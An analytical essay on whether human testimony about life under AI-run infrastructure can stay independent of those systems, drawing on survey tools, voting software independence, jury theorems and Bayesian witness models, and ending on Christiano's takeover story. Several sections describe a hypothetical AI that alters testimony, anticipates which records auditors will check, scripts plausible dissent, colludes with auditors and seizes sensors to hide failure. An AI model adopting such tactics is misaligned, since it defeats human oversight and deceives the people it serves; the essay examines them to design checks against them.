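# Whether human testimony can stay independent of AI systems that run a society's infrastructure

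## What a testimony channel is and where AI enters it

Testimony is a person's report of what they have lived through, felt or witnessed, offered for others to rely on. Courts, censuses and opinion polls all depend on it. A testimony channel is every step between the person's experience and the reader who acts on the report. People have long worried about who controls those steps, as when employers run their own staff surveys or prison guards open prisoners' letters. AI gives this worry a new form because if AI systems came to run a society's networks, records, deliveries and reference works, they would also run most of the ways people could tell anyone how life under those systems was going. The question is whether any channel could stay out of their control, and for how long.

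Almost no one has studied that question directly. The useful evidence comes from related fields such as election security, survey research and the law of evidence, and most of it concerns tools far weaker than a system that runs a town. Two terms help in applying this evidence. The managing system is the AI system (or several) that runs the infrastructure and whose conduct the testimony may bear on. A contact point is any step in a channel where the managing system could read, alter, delay, drop or shape a report.

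### One answer and its eight steps

Ruth lives in a hypothetical town run by AI systems. The council wants to know whether life there is good. When someone eventually asks Ruth, she says, "Good. I did wait nine weeks for the clinic, and I've stopped asking."

The council first has to pick Ruth, and it draws names from the residents' register. The managing system keeps that register, so this is the first point where the system can affect her testimony. If it lists her flat as vacant, nobody will ask her anything, and the results won't show that she is missing, because only people on the list can appear in them. The US Census Bureau is moving towards a mild version of this. *2030 Census* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the Bureau's plans to use machine learning to help build the national address list and to rely more on administrative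 records for people who do not respond. Bureau staff have presented a model that estimates the probability that each address is occupied, vacant or non-existent, using tax returns, Medicare enrolment, undeliverable mail and other data. In GovExec's *Census is planning on hiring fewer temporary workers for the 2030 count* (2025), an official of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that the smaller workforce and other changes could contribute to undercounts of certain groups. The Bureau's field tests in 2026 and 2028 should show whether that forecast holds.

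The next step is wording the questions. A respondent can bring up the clinic if asked "How is life in the town?" but not if asked "How satisfied are you with delivery times?" Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is developing a tool that writes some survey questions during the interview. According to *Survey Assist*, the agency's public record of the tool, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reads what a respondent typed about her job and writes follow-up questions if the answer is too vague to classify. Two respondents can therefore get different questions, and once the tool is live, no human will intervene in what it asks. The tool is still in its pilot phase, and its purpose, assigning industry and occupation codes, is largely harmless. Researchers at the US Census Bureau are also studying language models that draft and review survey questions.

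Then someone hears the answer and has to match it to the form. Ruth said "good", but the form offers "very good" and "fairly good". *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with an AI interviewer that phoned members of an American survey panel in spring 2025. When a respondent answered "liberal" to a question that offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the interviewer would enter "somewhat liberal" without asking which. The team noticed this when reviewing the first round of calls and had the system probe further in the second. The lead authors work for the company that built the interviewer, so their satisfaction figures should be treated with care, but here they are reporting a fault in their own product.

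The interviewer also affects how much people say. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a trained but non-expert human or an AI system. The AI interviewers asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 percent more text from students in roughly the same time. More text does not necessarily mean a more accurate account. Only students with an AI interviewer skipped questions.

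What Ruth said now has to become a record. English councils have begun to use AI for this step in social care. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe dozens of authorities piloting software that records, transcribes and summarises assessment meetings into standard templates. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found such transcription tools in use at 85 authorities, and mentions erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* includes the Ada Lovelace study's warning about "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented". Parker (2026), of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers far more time with the people in their care,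 but she worries about output that nobody reviews properly.

The record must travel to the council over a network or in a van that the managing system runs. The system could delay a batch of answers until after the budget vote, or lose it. The nearest present-day case is an interview conducted inside the product being discussed. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had Claude interview its users about AI, so both praise and complaints passed through Claude before reaching the company.

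An answer stored in a database is still exposed, because the system that keeps it can edit it and Ruth is unlikely to check. Under the ONS design she could not check, because respondents cannot see or correct the code that the model assigns and the software stores. The agency's defence is that the codes are used only to produce population figures, not to make decisions about individuals, which is reasonable for its purpose. But a council that asks whether life is good also works from totals, and a small bias in each stored answer would bias those totals.

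No councillor will read every answer, so someone summarises them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Specialists reviewed every summary before use and rejected 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Among users of the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in them (the survey had 26 usable replies, so that is probably six people). The summaries did not cite the passages of the transcript they were based on. Sources disagree about whether the tool is now in use. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, in a copy from April 2026, says it had not yet been rolled out, while Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, wrote in June that the Home Office was using it in casework. According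 to the minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, the official safeguard is that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. That requirement is in tension with the tool's main benefit, which was to cut the time spent reviewing transcripts by 23 minutes per case.

Summaries can also be biased. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often when describing men. The summaries more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. A summary could leave out Ruth's nine weeks in the same way, without anyone intending it.

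On a larger scale, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes Consult, a tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review into themes in about two hours. Officials report that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison exaggerates Consult's advantage because the tool had two chances to match. The gap is smaller on F1, a standard measure of agreement, where Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups and humans scored 0.74 against each other. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If those are person-hours, that is about a second and a half per response, so the experts cannot have reread them all, though the team did review stakeholders' responses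 by hand.

Finally, someone acts on the testimony. The council may fund the clinic, or the managing system may draft the budget and carry it out. If the system does this, it could set Ruth's answer aside even if every earlier step had gone well. The British government credits Consult with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) cites a US federal inventory of 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them "high-impact", and suggests that agencies could use AI to process large numbers of claims and comments from the public.

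Today these tools have different makers and owners, and apart from the Claude interviews, none of them runs what it helps people report on. They show where a system could affect a report and what kinds of errors occur. In Ruth's town, however, the same managing system is involved in all eight steps.

### Why ask Ruth at all

A system that ran a town would have a great deal of other data, such as delivery times, power use and how often each resident books the clinic. One could hope to infer wellbeing from these data instead of surveying residents.

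Ruth has stopped asking for appointments, so the booking log records falling demand, which looks the same as better health. Ruth experienced the wait and knows that she gave up, but the log holds only the resulting drop in requests.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives examples of interviews revealing what usage data would miss. It reports that many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what lay behind it, a wish to automate e-mail turned out to be a wish for more time with family. Usage data would have shown only the e-mail. One South Korean user said they had turned to Claude while a friendship was under strain and lost the friend that way. Those months would look like success on a chart of engagement. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, saying that surveys and usage analysis reveal what people do with AI, while open-ended interviews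 help explain why.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar gap at the scale of an economy. It argues that markets and states now serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI replaced these, output could grow while less and less of it met human needs, and the economy would still look healthy by traditional metrics. This scenario may not come about, but if it did, the metrics would be accurate but would not show whether people's needs were met, and people's own accounts would be among the few signs of the problem.

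Ruth can still mislead. She has direct access to her experience but not to its causes, so she may blame the booking software for a shortage of doctors. She may also be afraid to complain about the system that delivers her medicine. Leybzon and colleagues cite older research suggesting that people answer sensitive questions more candidly when no human interviewer is involved. This favours machine interviewers, but it applies poorly to a machine with power over the respondent. Ruth may also have adapted, so that after enough nine-week waits, nine weeks feels normal and she sincerely answers "good". Philosophers call this adaptive preference, and protecting the channel will not cure it. The log helps here because it still records the nine-week waits. Testimony and behavioural data can correct each other, provided the managing system does not supply both. A further problem is whether an AI system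 has itself shaped what she remembers and how she words it.

### When the system under judgment carries the judgment

A party has a conflict of interest when it has a stake in a judgment and the means to influence that judgment, even if it behaves well. A managing system that interviews Ruth about life under its management has such a conflict.

The Claude study is the clearest existing case of AI entering a testimony channel. Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, Claude-powered classifiers sorted their answers, and Claude picked out representative quotations. A small team at Anthropic also analysed the responses and reviewed the quotations chosen for publication. Nothing in the results looks like a cover-up. About 27 percent of respondents worried about unreliability, 19 percent said AI had not delivered what they hoped for, and Anthropic published complaints that name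 Claude, including one from an American who blamed it for reinforcing a false view of their family.

A subtler slant would still be hard to rule out. Reading every transcript once, at ten minutes each, would take about 13,400 hours, so a reader of the percentages is mostly trusting the classifiers. Anthropic redacted the names of other AI products, so a reader often cannot tell whether a complaint concerns Claude or a competitor. The company acknowledges that the respondents were active users who had already found the product worth keeping, and that the interview covered hopes before fears. Both limits of the design push answers towards praise, even without any influence from the model. In its next study, the company will ask whether Claude is making people's lives better, which is nearly the same as the council's question to Ruth.

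The conflict is different when the system being judged also reads the testimony. Anthropic says that its interview findings "help shape how we build Claude", but those findings reach the model through people at the company. In Ruth's town, the managing system might collect her answer and adjust the clinic's schedule itself, with nobody in between. This is better in one respect, because a system meant to serve residents well has good reason to collect accurate complaints, and there is no third party to mislead. But nobody else knows what Ruth said. If the wait stays at nine weeks, the council cannot tell whether the system weighed her complaint against other needs or discarded it. For government agencies, Caputo proposes giving overseers their own AI tools, backed by documentation and audits of each system. That helps to the extent that the overseers' tools are separate from the managing system.

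### Three kinds of managing system

Suppose the council's records show that Ruth answered "very good", with no mention of the clinic. Three different systems could have produced that entry.

One kind of system is honest but still distorts the testimony it handles. It has no stake in the answer, but rounds "good" upwards because of how its makers built it, just as the telephone interviewer settled on "somewhat liberal". These errors need not cancel out. If summaries play down women's needs, as the LSE researchers found, interviewing ten thousand more women only makes the council more confident in a wrong figure. But an honest system makes errors at the same rate whether or not anyone is checking, so people who listen again to a sample of calls will find them.

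Another system is rewarded for favourable reports, perhaps because its developers train it on satisfaction scores or because its contract depends on them. It can mislead people without planning to. It tries different wordings and calling times and keeps whatever brings in higher scores, so before long it is phoning Ruth just after a delivery has arrived on time. Each choice looks defensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than humans did. Here the errors are all biased towards favourable reports, and a check will reveal that bias as long as the check's result does not become part of the reward.

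The last kind of system deliberately deceives. It changes Ruth's answer so that the council will believe something false, and it considers the council's precautions when choosing which answers to change. None of the survey and transcription tools described above is known to do this, but it is the case to plan for if one takes the stronger arguments about AI risk seriously. Unlike the other kinds, this system behaves differently depending on whether it expects a check. If the council listens again to fifty calls and finds them all entered correctly, that is evidence that the other entries are accurate when the system is honest or merely rewarded, but not when a deceiving system could have worked out which fifty calls the council would choose.

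## What independence from AI means

"Independent of AI" can mean three different things. A council that has stopped trusting its recorded calls could send a clerk to Ruth's door to write down her answer in a notebook. Most people would call that answer independent of AI, but collecting it by hand doesn't guarantee independence in any of the three senses.

A channel is unmediated if it has no contact point with the managing system, and tamper-evident if interference by the system would leave traces that people can find without trusting the system. Testimony is uninfluenced if the system has not shaped its substance in the witness's mind. Any one of these properties can hold without the other two.

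Suppose the clerk picks Ruth's door by rolling dice over a paper street map, talks with her in a kitchen with no devices, writes her answer in pencil on a loose sheet and carries it back to the council. This channel is unmediated but not tamper-evident. If the managing system reached the sheet, perhaps through a cleaning robot in the town hall, it could swap in another pencilled sheet and nobody would notice. The system may also have influenced Ruth's answer of "good", because it writes the town's news, where she read last month that nine weeks is a short wait.

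Now suppose Ruth fills in a card, keeps a carbon copy and gives the card to a delivery robot. The council pins every card it receives to a wall, and residents come in to compare the cards with their copies. If the managing system changes a card, the person who wrote it can see the change. The channel is only tamper-evident, because the system has carried all the cards and may have read them, and Ruth's opinion may still come from the news.

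Testimony can also be free of an AI system's influence without being independent in any other way. Ruth counted the weeks herself by crossing off days on a wall calendar, and she types "nine weeks" into the town's app. The managing system didn't influence her count, but it runs the app. If it changed "nine" to "two", neither Ruth nor the council could compare the stored entry with the calendar, because Ruth would see only the calendar and the council only the entry.

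Some of these properties are much easier to establish than others. People can test tamper-evidence by deliberately altering a few cards and seeing whether anyone reports them. To show that a channel is unmediated, they need a complete list of what the managing system can reach, including the doorbell camera across the street. Ruling out influence is harder still, because nobody can observe what Ruth would have thought without the news.

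### Software independence in voting

The most exact work on tamper-evidence comes from elections. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, many American polling places adopted machines that recorded and counted votes in software alone. A bug or malicious code could change the result, and officials had no second record to compare it with. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a requirement that would rule out such machines. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome".

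Rivest and Wack assume that voting software contains undiscovered faults, since finding every fault in a large program is either impossible or extremely expensive. They accept such faults as long as none can change the result without leaving evidence that people can find. A paper record that each voter checks before casting the vote meets this requirement, because people can recount the paper. A machine without any such record fails it even if its software is perfect. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) points out that nobody can be more confident in such a machine's results than in the software and its installation.

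Officials could instead test the machines by running mock votes through them on election day. Rivest and Wack object that such a test looks for faults in the machine and does not reveal whether a fault changed the real result. It would probably have missed the fault in one machine that held 3,000 votes instead of the intended 10,000, which lost 4,400 votes and forced a partial re-run. The same problem is worse for a council that tests the town's survey by submitting complaints from invented residents to see whether they arrive, because a deceptive system that recognised the invented residents would handle their complaints perfectly.

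Rivest and Wack were also wary of using one machine to check another. A proposed requirement would have let voters confirm both copies of their vote through machines, as long as the copies were stored on systems from different vendors. They recommended dropping that option because both confirmations still depended on software. A council that uses a second AI system to check the managing system is in much the same position. The second system may catch many errors, but the council has to trust that the two do not share a flaw or an interest.

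Rivest and Wack call a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can both detect a wrong result and correct it without holding the election again. A paper trail allows this if the law accepts it as the official ballot, but not if it can only reveal errors. Ruth's carbon copy gives her card the strong form of independence, because the council can read the copy instead. A wax seal on an envelope provides only the weak form, because a broken seal shows that somebody opened the letter but not what it said before.

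Independence can also vary between witnesses. A blind voter may need software to read a printed ballot back to her, so a voting system that is software-independent for most voters may not be for her. In Ruth's town, the same would apply to anyone who relies on the managing system to translate the card or read it aloud. Some of those residents probably depend on the town's services more than Ruth does, so the council has particular reason to want their answers.

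### Which checks, and how many false alarms

In *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023), Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues stated the definition mathematically and found gaps in it. One is that "undetectable" has no clear meaning until someone lists the available methods of detection. They therefore define software independence relative to a set of audits, the checks that are legal, affordable and practical in a given election. The same voting system may qualify where officials can examine every hard disk but not where the law lets them count only paper. It may also come to qualify when someone invents a new forensic method, as DNA testing was for criminal investigation.

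Whether a letter is tamper-evident also depends on who checks it. A handwriting expert can find forgeries that a busy councillor cannot, so a letter may be tamper-evident only to a council that employs an expert. Checks can also stop working. If the managing system learns to imitate handwriting well enough to fool the expert, a letter that was tamper-evident last year no longer is, even though the letter itself hasn't changed.

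The original wording also doesn't penalize false alarms. Read literally, it admits a voting system whose audit rejects every result, because such an audit never accepts a wrong one. Jamroga and colleagues fix this with two error rates, each calculated for the most damaging attack available. ε is the largest chance that the audit rejects a correct result, and δ is the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one. An official who ignores the evidence and rejects the result at random with probability p achieves ε = p and δ = 1 − p. These add up to 1, so a useful audit must achieve ε + δ < 1. A full hand recount of well-kept paper brings both rates to zero.

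False alarms matter at least as much for testimony. Ruth may misremember what she wrote and accuse the system of altering her card. A managing system that expects unfavourable results could also break the seal on every envelope, without changing any answers, so that the council throws the survey out. Because ε covers the worst that an attacker can do, a high ε would indicate that the council's checks make the survey vulnerable to this kind of sabotage.

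Jamroga and colleagues add that anyone who raises an alarm must be able to produce evidence that something went wrong. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) describes a related property called dispute resolution, which a voting system has if a third party can correctly settle a dispute about who acted honestly. Suppose Ruth claims that she wrote "nine weeks", but the card on the wall reads "two". Her carbon copy is weak evidence if she could have made it that morning, but much stronger if the clerk signed it on the day Ruth filled in the card.

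None of this ensures that anyone checks the results. Bernhard and colleagues distinguish a verifiable system from a verified result. A verified result requires that enough people check carefully, that nobody can predict the audits, and that authorities act when a check fails. Jamroga and colleagues cite several studies finding that voters rarely check the printouts from voting machines. Their model assumes an attacker who knows the whole audit plan except for its random draws. The council's check of fifty calls may be too predictable to guard against such an attacker.

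### From votes to testimony

None of these authors applied the idea to testimony, and it needs some adjustment to fit. In a workable version, a testimony channel would be independent of the managing system if an undetected act of that system could not cause an undetectable change in what the testimony conveys to its reader.

"Act" covers more than software faults. It includes delaying a batch of answers until after the budget vote, phoning residents just after their deliveries arrive, and anything the system does through hardware or through the people who follow its instructions. *SOBA* (2011) notes that the voting definition extends naturally to hardware and election staff, and Bernhard and colleagues list other things one could demand independence from, such as the chain of custody for paper. In Ruth's town, the managing system may run most of them.

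The comparison with voting is weakest here. Jamroga and colleagues assume that an attacker can affect the audit only through the voting software. They treat the audit's own software as trustworthy because anyone who doubted it could rewrite it from scratch. In the town, the managing system may run the computers people would use to rewrite it, and perhaps the vehicle that brings the auditor. The council can rely only on checks that people can carry out without the system, so it has far fewer audits to choose from than an election office does.

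Testimony can be independent of the managing system and still depend on the people who handle it. Jamroga and colleagues describe a toy election in which one trusted official privately counts the paper ballots, compares the total with the scanner's and announces the result. Under their definition, this election is software-independent because the official would notice a faulty scanner. But he could announce any winner he liked. The clerk with the notebook could likewise misreport Ruth's answer. A council that removes AI from its channel usually has to trust more people.

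"What the testimony tells its reader" is also vaguer than an election outcome. An election has a few possible outcomes and a rule that turns votes into one of them, and the outcome can be right even when the count is slightly off. Accounts of people's lives have no such rule. If the system corrects Ruth's spelling, the reader loses nothing. If it removes "I've stopped asking", her rating is still "good", but the council no longer learns that the clinic's booking figures leave out people who gave up. The council has to decide beforehand what it wants to learn, because a channel might be independent for measuring the share of residents who rate life as good but not for learning their reasons.

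The definition also needs a starting point. Jamroga and colleagues start with the votes people express, on paper or on a screen, and leave aside what may have persuaded the voters beforehand. The equivalent for testimony is what Ruth is ready to say when the clerk arrives. If the managing system misleads her with a slanted question during the interview, that counts as interference with the channel. If it has spent a year persuading her through the news, the channel can transmit her words accurately even though they express the opinion the system promoted, so uninfluenced testimony has to remain a separate requirement.

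Independence in this sense doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Rivest and Wack note that their definition of software independence covers only accuracy, and that a similar one could be written for privacy. The adapted definition also covers only accuracy, so a system that reads Ruth's card without changing it passes. But if Ruth expects the system to read her card, and it also delivers her medicine, she may write "very good" even if she doesn't think so.

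### Missing and invented witnesses

Suppose 100 residents are ready to answer honestly, and 60 of them think life in the town is good. The managing system lists the flats of 30 discontented residents as vacant, so they are never asked. The council receives 70 genuine answers, 60 of them favourable. Every answer matches its carbon copy, but leaving out the 30 residents has raised the favourable share from 60 to 86 percent. A channel that protects only the answers it collects therefore cannot count as independent.

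Elections have a partial remedy. Bernhard and colleagues call a voting system collection-accountable if voting gives each voter evidence that would convince an independent party if her vote went missing. For Ruth, this could be a numbered receipt that the clerk signs when Ruth hands over her card. If her number is missing from the wall, she can prove that the council lost an answer.

The 30 residents in the "vacant" flats have no receipts because nobody approached them. Voting research helps less here, because Jamroga and colleagues leave the software that registers voters and checks their eligibility outside their definition. That is reasonable when other people look after the electoral roll, but in Ruth's town the managing system keeps the residents' register. The council would need to find people without starting from that register, such as by sending clerks to knock on every door in a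 few streets drawn by lot.

Knocking on doors also guards against the reverse trick of inventing residents. If the managing system adds 50 contented ones, the favourable share rises from 60 to 73 percent, and no real resident has any reason to complain. The equivalent in elections is ballot-box stuffing, which officials look for by checking the list of people who voted.

### Witnesses who agree

The council will read hundreds of cards and will probably be reassured if they agree. Agreement should reassure it less if the witnesses are not independent of one another, which is possible even if every card arrives intact.

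Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, illustrate independence with a murder inquiry. One source reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The way these reports fit together is impressive unless the sources met beforehand and made up the story, or all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest from it. On this account, independent sources report what they observed and are not influenced by other people's reports or the facts behind those reports.

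*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) separates four notions of independence, which differ in what a reader already knows when she asks whether one person's opinion helps to predict another's. Under unconditional independence, she knows nothing in advance, and Ruth's answer does not help her predict that of Ruth's neighbour Tom. This condition usually fails. If both are decent judges, Ruth's answer that life is good makes it more likely that life is good, and therefore more likely that Tom will say so.

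Ruth's and Tom's answers are state-conditionally independent if, once the reader knows whether life in the town is good, Ruth's answer no longer helps predict Tom's. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, usually relies on this notion. It states that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. But anything besides the truth that affects several people can make their answers dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. Even a reader who knows that the defendant is innocent can learn something about the weather from one juror's vote, and so something about the next juror's vote. The town's news could link Ruth's and Tom's answers in the same way.

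Common-cause-conditional independence means that people's opinions are independent once every shared cause, such as weather, news or evidence, is known. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that it holds if no opinion causes another and the probabilities fit the network of causes. Its drawback is that the truth may not be among the shared causes. For example, jurors may suspect a defendant because they learn that he bought cyanide. The purchase also made a poisoning easier, but the poisoning itself did not cause their suspicion. Someone who knows only the shared causes still does not know the right verdict, so she cannot treat the jurors as independently right or wrong. Problem-conditional independence means that opinions are independent once both the shared causes and the truth are known. It can fail in unusual cases, such as when people's predictions of a bank run help to cause one.

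Witnesses who are kept apart can still be statistically dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but voters still share evidence, concepts and surroundings, which usually make them err together. If Ruth and Tom testify in separate rooms, they can't confer, but the news they both read at breakfast can still lead them to the same mistake.

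Asking more people doesn't solve the problem either. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the jury theorem, some problems are easy, and each person is right with a probability p above one half. Others are hard because the shared evidence misleads everyone, and each person is right with probability only 1 − p. They prove that as the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the problem was easy. If there is a 30 percent chance that the managing system's news has misled the whole town about how well it is doing, the majority view of ten thousand residents deserves no more than about 70 percent confidence.

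### What a common source costs

Suppose each of three residents says "life is good" with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it is not. That answer is four times as probable if life is good as if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 4. If the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, the ratios multiply, and three favourable answers have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A council that began with even odds should now be about 98 percent confident that life is good.

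Now add a 10 percent chance that the managing system has scripted all three residents to say "good" whatever the truth. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^3}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^3} = \frac{0.5608}{0.1072} \approx 5.2$$

and the council's confidence drops to 84 percent. Most of the damage is in the lower half of the fraction. If life is bad, three independent residents would all say "good" only 0.8 percent of the time, so even a modest chance of a script becomes the likeliest explanation of their agreement.

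More witnesses make things worse. The table keeps the same assumptions, including even odds at the start, and adds unanimous residents.

| Residents who all say "good" | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 10% chance of a script | Chance of a script, given the answers | Chance that life is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 18% | 75% |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 30% | 84% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 40% | 80% |
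| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 67% | 66% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.1 | 95% | 52% |

The council's confidence that life in the town is good peaks when three witnesses all say so. If twenty all say "good," the council can be 95 percent sure that there was a script, because honest residents in a good town would sometimes disagree, and the chance that twenty of them would all say "good" is only about 1 percent. The council then knows hardly more about life in the town than when it started.

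Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same pattern in police identity parades in *Too good to be true* (2016). They used error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent. They supposed that 1 parade in 100 was so badly run that nine witnesses in ten would pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could then establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. Even with 1 bad parade in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, condemned him unanimously.

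Their model assumes that a failure affects every witness or none, and that the answers of failing witnesses carry no information about the truth. A managing system might instead influence people's answers only slightly. Gunn and colleagues show that if a faulty test still carries a little information, confidence first falls and then recovers as results accumulate. If the influence is mild, a council may therefore learn something from a very large survey that it would not learn from a small one.

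Some dissent can be reassuring, because it rules out a script that makes everyone say "good". If 16 of the 20 residents say "good" and 4 do not, the likelihood ratio jumps to 4¹², about 17 million. But a deceiving system could anticipate this and script a few complaints. If its script imitates the mix of answers that a contented town would give, the ratio cannot rise much above 10, however many residents the council asks. The limit is 1 divided by the chance of a script, so cutting that chance from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the limit to about 100. The council would therefore gain more from a few witnesses whom the system could not have scripted than from thousands of scriptable ones.

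Agreement can also be worthless when witnesses aren't following a script. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) reviews a dispute about witnesses whose individual reports carry no weight. The philosopher Laurence BonJour held that enough agreement among such witnesses would still point to the truth if they were independent. Michael Huemer proved that under the usual rules of probability it would not. If fear makes each resident say "good" with probability 0.8 whether life is good or bad, each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do a thousand of them together. Poston replies that a different model, which scores how well hypotheses explain the reports, does give such agreement weight. Perhaps it should when nothing is known about the witnesses. In Ruth's town, though, a single script would also explain twenty matching answers very simply.

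Residents who give details are more useful than residents who choose between "good" and "bad". *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) discusses two eyewitnesses who independently tell the same unusual story. Liars working separately would be unlikely to invent the same thing, so the two accounts together can be stronger evidence than the sum of their separate weights. If Ruth and Tom both mention that the clinic cancels appointments whenever it rains, they are unlikely to have invented that detail separately. But someone could have supplied it to both of them, and the council would still have to find out whether anyone did.

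### A letter, a conversation and a tape

Suppose Ruth writes to the council by hand and one of the managing system's robots carries the letter. Her testimony then depends on the system for delivery. If Ruth keeps a countersigned copy and a councillor compares it with the letter that arrives, the council can detect changes and restore the original wording. A lost letter is harder to detect because a council that does not expect it will not miss it. Ruth would need to expect a receipt and keep asking if none came. The copy also does not keep the letter private, since the robot can read it through the envelope.

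Now suppose Ruth and Tom talk on a bench with no device in earshot. The managing system cannot change Ruth's words on their way to Tom, so the channel is unmediated and satisfies the adapted definition. But both of them read the news that the system writes. If they agree that the town is doing well, Tom may have learned little beyond what he had already read. How much he learns depends on the subject. Ruth knows from her calendar that she waited nine weeks, but both of them probably rely on the news to judge whether that is a long wait. A neighbour who has just returned from six months elsewhere would be a better check on their shared opinion than another regular reader.

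Finally, the clerk records Ruth on an old cassette machine, built long before the managing system and never connected to anything. The system cannot alter her words while the tape is running, but it may have chosen Ruth and written the clerk's questions, and it may run the archive where the cassette is stored. If it can imitate her voice, it could have a new answer recorded on the same model of machine and swap the cassettes. The council might detect the swap through a documented chain of custody or a second cassette in Ruth's drawer, but not from the age of the recorder. Age would protect what Ruth says from the system's influence only if the recording were made before the system existed, and then she could not have described life under it.

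## The argument that no channel can stay independent

Ruth's letter, her conversation on the bench and her cassette all left the managing system some way to affect what others learned from her. A pessimist would expect the same of any other channel, and can give a general argument for it with four premises:

1. Every usable channel touches AI-run infrastructure somewhere.
2. The managing system is under pressure to produce favourable reports.
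3. A more capable system will find contact points that people overlook.
4. People cannot devise new checks as fast as the system changes.

Even the clerk's notebook fits the first premise, because the system delivers the paper and pays the clerk's wages. If all four premises hold, the system has an opportunity to interfere, a reason to do it and a growing ability to do it unnoticed, while the council falls further behind. Eventually the council would receive good news whatever life in the town was like.

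Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. Its parts come from writing on AI risk, which mostly concerns cameras, audits and test scores. People rely on survey answers, as they do on sensor readings, to learn about situations they can't see, so much of the reasoning carries over. But no one has tested it on testimony.

### A story in which every report is good

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave the fullest version of this argument in a 2021 short story. In the story, AI systems take over factories, shipping, construction and investment. People soon find the work too complicated to follow, so they judge it by results, such as whether the products are good and whether the money in their accounts grows.

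Some of the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it still make everything look fine.

People respond sensibly each time they discover a fraud. They penalise the systems, correct the false figures used in training, add satellites and cameras, and audit the auditors. This works for a long time, because the systems learn to avoid anything that people would later recognise as fraud. But the penalties apply only to fraud that people discover, so training does not favour an honest system over one that cheats without getting caught.

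Eventually machines build the sensors and investigate the alarms. Some AI auditors report no problems. Others, which people have trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can never explain it in a way people understand. People hear so many warnings that they can no longer tell which are real. The enormous system they have built ensures that nobody ever reports trouble. At the end, AI systems seize the sensors and data centres and replace the records with ones that always show good news, so no report shows that everyone is dead or powerless.

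Christiano did not think this was the most likely future. He wrote that alignment was somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in the story than he expected, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also expected people to have more time to solve the problem than his characters do. He thought one of the story's least realistic features was that every system keeps trying to make things look good to people, as its training rewarded, and never develops another goal. Without that assumption, the failure would usually come sooner, though there might also be more technical ways to prevent it. When a reader suggested an international agreement to halt development until people understood the technology better, he replied that this might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster.

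Testimony would have helped Christiano's characters less than one might hope. Until shortly before the end, most of them are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, and an honest survey would have found the same. Ruth can report a nine-week wait because she lived through it, but she can't report that someone has weakened the town's sensors. She does understand the wait, though, so a council asking about clinics doesn't face the problem Christiano's characters have when they take a factory apart and find machinery they can't make sense of.

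### Telling a good outcome from a good reading

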